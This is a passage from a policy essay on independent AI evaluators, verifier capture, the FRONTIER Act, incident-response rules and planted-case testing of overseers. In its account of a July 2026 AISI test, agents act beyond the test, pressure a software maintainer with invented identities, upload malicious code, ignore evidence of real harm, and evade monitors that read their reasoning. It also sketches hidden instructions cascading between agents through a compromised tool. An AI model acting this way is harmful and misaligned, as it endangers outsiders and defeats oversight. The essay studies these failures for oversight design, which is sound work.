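| Pay for accuracy | Evaluators earn more when reruns match their results | Many judgements about risk have no single correct reading |

The number of reports is also much smaller. An evaluator might write only two a year about one developer. If someone rechecked a random fifth of the reports in full, a lenient evaluator would have a 64% chance of going the whole year without a check. Rerunning a fifth of the tests in every report would be better.

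The public body would also need a say in which tests are run, because rechecking can show that an evaluator made up or misreported a result, but not that the evaluator chose the wrong tests.

### The case for competing verifiers

Several American proposals rely on independent verification organisations, which are licensed private verifiers. In the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's version, called "regulatory markets", the government decides how safe AI must be, and developers have to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The policy writer Dean Ball favours "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

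Supporters of these proposals point out that government agencies understand the most advanced models less well than the companies building them do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They expect private verifiers to be closer to the technology, and competition to push those verifiers to improve their tests.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Verifiers could then compete to please developers by offering easy certificates, much as competition produced cheap audits in Gujarat. The power to cancel a verifier's licence might deter this, but only if the government can recognise bad work.

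Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that checking private auditors' results would require the government to duplicate their work by running its own tests. That is true, but Gujarat's experience suggests that repeating a fifth of that work might be enough.

States have started to try the idea. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that creates a multi-year pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but wouldn't protect it completely. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, failed this session. It would have gone further by shielding developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.

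In a system like Connecticut's, approving five verifiers instead of one adds expertise but also gives developers more verifiers to choose from. If the state assigned verifiers itself, it could keep the added expertise without letting developers choose.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. Fathom (2026) welcomed it as the most complete federal framework so far for independent verification. In September, the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Even the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had not reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the current session ends in early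 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would apply its verification rules to developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each developer would have to retain a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report simultaneously to the developer and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This is a useful protection because the developer couldn't quietly negotiate changes before the government saw the report.

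Several other provisions would make capture harder. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they could lose their licences if that independence weakened. They could also lose their licences if a model they had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless they had already reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check earlier findings, though the bill doesn't say how often. Rechecking a fixed share of findings, chosen at random, would probably deter leniency better, because verifiers couldn't hope that the Under Secretary would never order a recheck.

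The developer would still choose its verifier. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the details of the verifiers' conflict-of-interest rules. It is more specific about a separate annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety plan. The auditor and developer could have no financial interest in each other, and payment couldn't depend on the result. But even a flat fee gives an auditor a reason to please a client that can hire someone else next year. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but thinks it still lacks truly independent verification.

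The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. This might persuade more organisations to become verifiers, but a careless verifier would risk little except losing its licence.

Enforcement would be more widely shared. State attorneys general could choose to receive verifiers' reports and sue developers that broke the rules, so a developer couldn't prevent every lawsuit by winning over one federal official. But a federal lawsuit would stop states from suing over the same violations while it lasted, so a half-hearted federal case could delay theirs.

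In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce alone would decide whether to suspend a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and after a further finding for 90 days at a time. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need their agreement. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds. To avoid a suspension, a developer would therefore have to win over only the Secretary.

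The bill would also prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers for independent verification, safety disclosures or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. One set of rules would be easier for developers to follow, but if the federal system became too lenient, states could do less about it.

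### Insurers and rival companies as overseers

One alternative, which the AI Frontiers essay proposes, is to make developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk also has money at stake. A developer could still look for the most lenient insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, whereas a verifier might lose nothing.

An insurer's incentive to prevent harm is limited by the size of its policy. Thomas points out that private insurers together offer American nuclear plants only $500 million of cover, with the government providing further cover above that. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but an insurer covering $500 million would expect to lose only $500,000, so it would have less reason to prevent a disaster than to prevent small accidents. Cyber insurers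 also struggled for decades to reduce their customers' risks, and later progress came mostly from basic precautions such as installing software updates.

Thomas would have AI companies regulate one another under government supervision, as American stockbrokers do. Every brokerage firm has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes binding rules, inspects its members and can expel them from the industry. A federal agency approves FINRA's rules. Thomas would have Congress require the leading AI developers to join a similar body, probably built from their existing association, the Frontier Model Forum.

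Compulsory membership would stop companies from choosing a lenient regulator, because there would be only one. It would also keep companies that spend more on safety from falling behind rivals that spend less. Staff from the companies could help write the technical rules, so the regulator would know more than an ordinary agency.

The danger is that all the companies might prefer weak rules, even though each would like its rivals to obey them. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, all of them powerful. Thomas would give each company a seat on the board and add independent directors. With twelve companies, the board would need thirteen independent directors for them to hold a majority. Thomas also recommends strong protection for whistleblowers and a government agency willing to step in. He argues that technology companies already influence AI policy through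 lobbying that the public can't see. An open process would improve on that, but with a single regulator, companies would have only one body to capture.

### Evaluators inside the companies

While Congress considers these ideas, companies have been making their own arrangements. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared this to having supervisors work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

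Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. A month later, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The main terms are as follows.

| Question | Anthropic's arrangement with METR | OpenAI's pilots with four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluators? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What access do they get? | Six people have access similar to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Each assessor works within an agreed scope |
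| Who controls publication? | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay |
| Who can redact? | Anthropic, for some sensitive findings | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who can end the access? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which can also decline to extend a pilot |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto publication. This is a real gain, because an evaluator who can publish bad news without permission is much harder to capture than one who needs it. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) stresses that Anthropic keeps the power to redact, which can still weaken a report considerably.

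Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's first assessment under the new access. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers, and it left METR free to state its main conclusions about risk. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see how much they are missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

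The FRONTIER Act would handle this better. Its Under Secretary could read a verifier's full report and, if a federal or state official complained, decide whether the published version left out too much.

OpenAI's pilots are narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or their developer's controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can study training, testing and use inside the company. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which gives it some of the protection that METR has at Anthropic.

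NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilots as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. A short pilot also gives assessors a reason to be agreeable if they hope for a second one.

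### How independent the evaluators are

METR seems well protected from financial dependence, the most obvious kind. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million for risk assessments and other work, so its evaluators don't need a fee from the company they are assessing. It also works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so losing access to one wouldn't end its work. But a mistake or bias at METR could now affect oversight of both companies.

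Apollo Research and Transluce also offer software for monitoring or studying AI agents. An AI company could in principle be a customer of the organization that assesses it, so assessors should publish what they receive from the companies they assess.

Friendship between overseers and the people they oversee may be harder to deal with. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would usually have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

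The last point seems the strongest, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. METR could announce publicly that it had lost access, and the prospect of that embarrassment might deter Anthropic, but only if people were paying attention. The social ties are harder to judge, because the few people who understand the most advanced models tend to know each other, and excluding everyone with a friend at a laboratory might leave nobody qualified. Evaluators could at least keep people with close personal ties to a company off assessments of it.

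Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to other organisations. Its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish. Using several evaluators adds expertise, but it could let a company send its most embarrassing questions to the evaluator least free to publish the answers. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this. A company could rule it out by giving all evaluators the same right to describe what they were not allowed to see.

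### Employees who talk to evaluators

Even an independent evaluator depends on employees who know where to look. Employees whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and if they fear being fired for it, they may decide it is safest to say nothing.

OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include discussions with employees. Such protocols should define in advance what staff may share, and let evaluators interview employees without a manager present. If the company thinks someone has shared too much, a person outside its management should review the case before any dismissal. The company could still punish real leaks, but would find it harder to use secrecy rules against people who report problems.

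### Choosing evaluators for the release decision

Under the 4-of-5 rule, the company needs both outside evaluators to agree if the government institute refuses. If the company could pick the evaluators, it would only need to find two lenient ones.

A lottery would make this much harder. Suppose the company has won over two of the six qualified evaluators on the membership list, and a public draw selects two for each release. The chance of drawing both captured evaluators is 1 in 15. With only three qualified evaluators on the list, it would be 1 in 3. Paying to train more evaluators may therefore do as much to prevent capture as stricter conflict-of-interest rules.

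Evaluators take time to learn how a company works, so the institute could draw them for a year at a time instead of for every release. It could also forbid them to take a job or contract from the company for some time afterwards. It should announce the draw only shortly before the year begins, so that the company has less time to win over the evaluators.

The company should pay a fixed annual levy to an account that the institute controls, whatever the evaluators conclude. Each year, the institute should have a different evaluator rerun a random fifth of the tests in every report. Only the institute should be able to end an evaluator's access early, and it should have to publish its reasons.

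These rules give the institute a lot of power, and the government could have its own reasons to want a model released. The institute might then vote with the company, giving them three votes together, and they would need only one evaluator to join them. Selecting evaluators by a public lottery that anyone can check would stop the institute from also choosing that evaluator. The evaluators should also be free to publish their findings without the institute's permission.

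## Preparing for incidents: who can stop a system and who must be told

If a deployed model starts attacking computers, its overseers may have only minutes to stop it, and every approval they must get first will use up some of that time.

### The time each approval takes

Suppose five overseers are on call, and each answers an alarm after a random, exponentially distributed delay averaging 60 minutes. This means that someone who hasn't answered yet is equally likely to answer in the next minute no matter how long ago the alarm went off. When m overseers have yet to answer, the next answer takes 60/m minutes on average. So the first answer takes an average of 12 minutes, the second another 15, the third another 20, the fourth another 30 and the last another 60.

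| Overseers who must agree to a stop | Average time | Chance of stopping within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 12 minutes | 99% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 27 minutes | 94% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 47 minutes | 74% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 77 minutes | 39% |
| All 5 | 137 minutes | 10% |

These figures assume that the overseers' delays are independent, which is false if they all sleep at the same time. If all five live in one time zone and answer nothing for the same eight hours each night, a third of incidents will begin in those hours and go unanswered for an average of four hours until morning. That adds at least 80 minutes to every average in the table, so even the first answer takes about an hour and a half. If the overseers live far enough apart that at least three are always awake, the first answer takes 20 minutes or less on average.

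Decisions take even longer, 167 minutes on average, if all five overseers must join a half-hour call before anyone votes, even when only three votes are needed. If each overseer waits for the previous one's approval before starting, three approvals take 180 minutes and five take 300.

### One party stops, several restart

The usual remedy is to let any one overseer stop the system and to require several to start or restart it. This makes false stops more common. Suppose each of the five overseers wrongly stops a harmless system once every two years. Together they cause 2.5 false stops a year. If each stop lasts a day, users lose 2.5 days of service a year.

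Requiring a second overseer to confirm each stop would prevent nearly all of these false stops, but it would delay every genuine stop by 15 minutes on average. With one genuine emergency a year, letting one overseer act alone is better if a day offline does less harm than six minutes of the emergency. If false stops last four hours instead of a day, that threshold rises to 36 minutes. Shortening false stops is therefore often better than making every stop harder.

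Some false stops are deliberate. A rival might bribe an overseer, a thief might steal an overseer's password, or an overseer might threaten to stop the system in order to win a contract. Stopping a system can also be dangerous. If an AI system defends a hospital's network, an attacker could stop it just before breaking in, so a simpler backup should take over whenever a system is stopped.

An expiry date on each stop limits the damage from all of these. One overseer's stop could lapse after a fixed time unless a quorum extends it, much as the FRONTIER Act's emergency suspensions would end after 45 days without a further finding. The time limit has to be longer than any period when the other overseers might all be unavailable. If the limit were four hours and the others were asleep for eight, a dangerous system could restart before any of them woke up. The overseer who ordered the stop also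 can't be allowed to renew it alone, or it could continue indefinitely without a quorum.

Someone should review every stop afterwards, and an overseer who acted in bad faith should lose the power to act alone. Punishing honest mistakes would be unwise because it would make overseers hesitate to stop a system.

Cryptocurrency networks have some experience with emergency councils. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council of twelve elected members, nine of whom must agree to an emergency action. On 18 April 2026, thieves took about $290 million from a project called Kelp DAO. Kelp's own emergency signers paused its software within an hour. Arbitrum's council froze about $71 million of the stolen money more than two days after the theft.

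Collecting nine approvals took only part of that time, because the council also heard from law enforcement about who the thief was. A high threshold also makes sense for a council that can take control of anyone's money, since a mistake could do lasting harm, whereas pausing software is easy to undo.

### The July 2026 incident at the AI Security Institute

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

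From 25 to 28 July, agents in ten of these runs acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

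AISI found no evidence that the attempts harmed anyone. It also concluded that several nearly succeeded and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, stopped them. The person who prevented the worst outcome was not involved in the test.

AISI had several chances to prevent the incident. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault. OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions specified which simulated networks the agents could attack, but not how they could use the internet.

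On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and about an hour after the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

Since AISI ran the test, it could stop the agents without asking anyone. If it had needed approval from three of five overseers like those in the table, stopping them might have taken another 47 minutes. That is a serious delay, but the agents had been acting outside the test for up to three days before anyone noticed. Monitoring the runs live would have saved far more time than any change to the approval rule.

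### Who heard about it, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The agents' actions outside the test begin |
| 28 July | AISI detects the activity and contains it |
| 29 July | Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber capabilities, tells OpenAI about a separate incident |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes a report on three more incidents |
| 3 August | AISI tells OpenAI about its incident, according to OpenAI |
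| 4 August | AISI and OpenAI publish their accounts |

OpenAI therefore heard from AISI six days after AISI contained the activity, and one day before the public did. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publishing, and worked with it to clean up and notify users. AISI also contacted other affected parties. Its report does not include dates for these contacts or for when it told Anthropic, so only OpenAI's wait can be measured.

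Neither account attributes the wait to shared oversight. AISI spent days reviewing the 122 runs, only one of which involved misconduct by an OpenAI model, so AISI may not have realized this at first. Telling OpenAI earlier wouldn't have stopped the agents sooner, because AISI had already shut them down. But OpenAI could have used those six days to warn anyone else who was testing the same model with its filters off.

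A simple rule would avoid the problem by requiring that every developer with a model in the test be told before anyone works out whose model misbehaved. Some developers would get a false alarm, but this would do them little harm.

### Outside testers as a source of incidents

Irregular's incident started when its test environment was connected to the internet by accident. Its staff had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one. Irregular paused its tests and notified those affected. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had not finished its audit but had found no harm beyond that site's own data.

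Irregular also reported that related incidents in the same environment involved other laboratories. Developers that use the same tester can therefore all be affected by its mistakes, just as monitors that read the same invoice can all be affected by an error in it.

Anthropic traced four incidents of its own to tests built by one outside partner, which it did not name. In each, a mistake left Claude with internet access although its instructions said it had none. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed some records, and the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August, when staff were gathering records for an outside investigation by METR.

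Ordinary attackers are a danger too. In May 2026, some tried to read METR's internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. They failed, but METR treated the attempt and the earlier theft of a key as near misses and spent more on security.

Each outside overseer with privileged access is therefore another place where an incident can start. But keeping all testing inside the company wouldn't remove the danger, since OpenAI has reported a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. METR's first scan of its own tests found no sign that agents had attacked outsiders.

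In response, Anthropic set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with testers on isolation, monitoring, incident reporting and when to stop a test.

### What the institute's testing revealed

The same tests uncovered a fault that Anthropic's own checks had missed. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

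In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI then investigated why the incident had happened. They recreated it in a simulation with no internet access and restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code. Each time, they edited its summary of the work so far to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

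Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. But when the researchers questioned it separately about the same situation, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Adding a section telling it not to attack worked much better, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, but its result is harder to trust because its good behavior may have come partly from suspecting that its alignment was being tested.

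One of the six was Mythos 5.1, which AISI did not get before its release. Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. AISI's later work therefore partly made up for its lack of access before the release.

Anthropic's separate analysis also found that Mythos 5 tended to dismiss evidence that it was acting in the real world. The two investigations support each other, but they are not fully independent because the teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings. Both also rely on simulations, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently outside one.

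Anthropic tested whether its AI monitors would have caught its own incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed it, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. This is another reason to judge an agent by its actions rather than its explanations.

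AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most testing only at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Before restarting the riskiest tests, it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It took AISI an hour to stop and two months to restart. Those times seem about right for tests like these, but during those two months the public had less warning about what new models could do.

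That warning is valuable. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network that AISI had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). A government that stopped all such testing would avoid causing incidents, but it would learn about these abilities later, perhaps from an attacker.

### Failures that no single operator can halt

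AISI could shut down its agents on its own, but it needed GitHub's help to remove what they had left behind. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute examine much larger failures of this kind in their report for the Australian government.

In one example, agents at many companies use the same public tool, such as a feed of market data. An attacker compromises the tool, which then sends hidden instructions along with the data. Some agents obey, and others pass the instructions on in summaries to agents elsewhere. Within hours, the instructions are running at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with each other. Each company can switch off its own agents, and the tool's operator can withdraw the tool, but nobody can stop the instructions everywhere.

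Letting any one party stop the system no longer saves much time, because each party can stop only its own part. A compromise may keep spreading until the last operator acts. If ten operators each respond after an average of 60 minutes, the first does so after 6 minutes on average, but the last takes nearly three hours. In that time, a compromise that doubled every 20 minutes could grow more than 400-fold.

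When organisations run agents in a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, they can agree on rules before an incident happens. Reid and colleagues recommend a joint response plan for data leaks, compulsory sharing of incident reports, and records that each participant signs so that investigators can combine them. The marketplace can also install circuit breakers, which pause activity automatically when many agents act in the same unusual way, as stock exchanges pause trading during a crash. An automatic pause doesn't depend on a person being available to respond, but choosing the right trigger is hard.

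On the open internet, the parties have no such rules. Reid and colleagues identify several missing agreements:

- Operators have no way to halt activity across platforms, since existing halts work within one platform.
- They have no procedure for restoring earlier, safe versions of tools across several registries at once. (A registry is a public list from which agents pick up tools.)
- They have no forum in which to plan a joint response, and no legal cover for acting together.
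- It is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wide halt and interrupted other people's business.

The last gap could matter most in the first hour of an incident. An operator that fears a lawsuit for a false alarm but expects no penalty for waiting has good reason to wait. A law could protect operators that halt a service in good faith for a short, fixed period, while leaving them liable for malicious or needlessly long halts.

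Exchanges already have circuit breakers, software registries can restore old versions, and computer emergency teams coordinate responses to ordinary cyberattacks. But no standards body has brought these operators together to combine their measures. Until one does, a company can at least limit how fast its own agents act and spend, so that a failure it can't stop elsewhere does less damage inside the company.

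### An incident plan for the five reviewers

Of the five reviewers in the release decision, only the company's safety team and board committee can take a model offline. If both wanted to keep a dangerous model running, the three outside reviewers could only publish a warning or ask a court or minister to act. Letting any one of the five order a stop would be safer.

The reviewer would send a signed order, and a program at the company would automatically take the model offline, so that nobody there could ignore or delay the order. This works only while the company hosts the model. If the company has published the weights, no reviewer can recall the copies.

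A stop ordered by one reviewer should last 24 hours, long enough for the others to wake up and look at the evidence. If a second reviewer supports it within that time, the model stays offline until four of the five approve a restart. Otherwise, service resumes. Two reviewers can already block a release under the 4-of-5 rule, so this doesn't increase their share of the power.

Each reviewer could order one such stop every 90 days without a second signature. A malicious reviewer acting alone could then keep the model offline for about four days a year, and two working together could keep it offline indefinitely.

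The head of the safety team, who already has the duty to answer objections, would also have the duty to respond to incidents.

| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Whoever finds the problem | Stop any test they are running, then alert the head of the safety team and the government institute |
| 15 minutes after the alert | The head of the safety team | Confirm that they are handling it, and stop the model if harm may be continuing; otherwise the duty passes to the deputy |
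| 1 hour | The head or deputy | Tell all five reviewers, even if nobody knows the cause, and warn anyone in immediate danger |
| 24 hours | Whoever was running the model | Tell everyone else affected, and every developer with a model in the same test |
| 72 hours | Whoever was running the model | Send the reviewers a written account that separates facts from guesses |
| Before a restart | All five reviewers | Examine the fix and vote, with four approvals needed |

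Under these deadlines, AISI would have told OpenAI by 29 July. The first messages would deliberately contain little. They can safely cover what happened and whom it affected, and leave the reasons for later, because early explanations may have to be withdrawn. In its report of 30 July, for example, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

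Every party also needs records good enough to write such an account. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check now whether their logs would let them reconstruct an agent's instructions, outside contacts and approvals. The reviewers should agree in advance who may read unedited transcripts. AISI and Anthropic had to settle those terms during their investigation.

If the incident starts at an outside evaluator, the company should be able to suspend that evaluator's access at once. But the company might use a small incident as an excuse to get rid of a critic. The suspension should therefore lapse after 24 hours unless the government institute extends it, and the evaluator should keep its vote while suspended. If the incident starts at the institute, as it did at AISI, the two outside evaluators should decide together whether to extend the suspension, and one of them should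 check the repairs before the institute regains access to the model.

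## Testing an arrangement that already exists

A company could adopt every rule described so far and still not know whether its overseers would catch a dangerous model. Its record of past decisions isn't enough to tell. If the five reviewers have unanimously approved ten models in a row, and all ten were safe, those approvals are no evidence of how the reviewers would treat a dangerous one.

The record may even be a bad sign. If each reviewer independently refused 10% of safe models, ten unanimous approvals, or 50 individual ones, would happen only about once in 200 tries (0.9⁵⁰). So these reviewers are much more accurate than that, copying each other, or approving whatever they see.

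Someone has to test a shared oversight arrangement to find out whether it makes AI safer. A tester can hide dangerous items in the reviewers' ordinary work, compare the arrangement with a simpler one, or order a stop and time how long it takes.

### Planted cases

A planted case is an item the tester knows is bad and mixes into real work without telling the reviewers. The secrecy matters because people miss far more when they don't expect to find anything. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

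Experts have the same weakness. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of all cases. No radiologist reported recognising a planted mammogram. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed only 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, seven were found by all six.

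The two conditions differed in setting, a clinic and a laboratory, as well as in how rare the cancers were. But people presumably try harder with real patients, which makes the result more worrying. Dangerous actions by AI agents are also rare, so a human overseer who does well on a test where half the cases are dangerous may do much worse at work. An AI monitor that judges each item separately probably doesn't have this problem, because it has no memory of how rare attacks have been.

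Airports routinely plant test cases. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags, and screeners find out at once whether they caught each one. Under European rules, many airports retrain screeners who catch too few. Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

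That figure may make the screeners look better than they are. Screeners at the airport judged 34% of the images to be visibly artificial or to show something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. A screener can catch such an image by noticing that it is fake, which doesn't help with real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that baggage screeners elsewhere have missed as many as 95% of rare targets, though in a different test.

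Who runs the test also matters. The US Transportation Security Administration sent role players through checkpoints to test its own screeners. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an independent contractor then ran similar tests, and its results indicated that the agency's figures probably overstated how well screeners did. Some airports had not reported their test results.

Asking overseers how sure they are is a poor substitute for testing them with planted cases. In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they missed 43 of 71 such defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4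 or 5 out of 5.

Time was a better guide, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the difference may be time spent fixing the code. A visible failure also made people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest planting cases throughout the year rather than in one annual exercise.

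Planting test cases changes reviewers' performance as well as measuring it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets helped people find other rare targets, but mainly ones that looked like those planted. If a tester plants only weapons instructions, reviewers may get better at spotting those but not deception. The tester should keep varying the kind of danger planted and watch for false alarms. In a simulation of breast screening, planted cases helped people find more targets but nearly tripled their false alarms, so they were no better than two readers at telling cancers from normal scans (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*).

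### How many planted cases are enough

A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence than it looks. If reviewers truly miss a share m of dangerous cases, they catch all n planted ones with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that still gives them a 5% chance of a perfect score is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If reviewers catch all 20 planted cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate is 13.9%, so they could still be missing about one dangerous case in seven. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 planted cases without a miss, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

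On paper, a 4-of-5 rule has a 0.05% rate of wrong approvals. Confirming that rate would take about 6,000 planted cases without a single wrong approval, which is too many to be realistic. But a test with 20 planted cases could refute it. If the true rate were 0.05%, two or more wrong approvals would occur by chance in fewer than one in 20,000 such tests.

Planted cases can show whether overseers miss the same cases only if every overseer reviews each one and the tester records every verdict. Testing the overseers on different cases gives only their individual miss rates.

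Planted cases suit the monitoring of agents' actions, because a busy system handles thousands of actions a day and a tester can hide a few hundred planted ones among them. Major releases happen only a few times a year, so the tester can hide dangerous versions among smaller updates. But planted dangerous versions will then be far more common than real ones, and the reviewers will probably seem more alert than they normally are. Someone outside the group must keep the list of planted cases and make sure that none goes into use.

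### Comparison with a simpler arrangement

Even an accurate group may be no better than a cheaper arrangement. The best evidence comes from breast-cancer screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram and researchers have tested whether both are necessary.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two systems. In the standard system, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

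Cancers that everyone missed are the hardest thing to measure in screening. The researchers waited two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January.

| Measure | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
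|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
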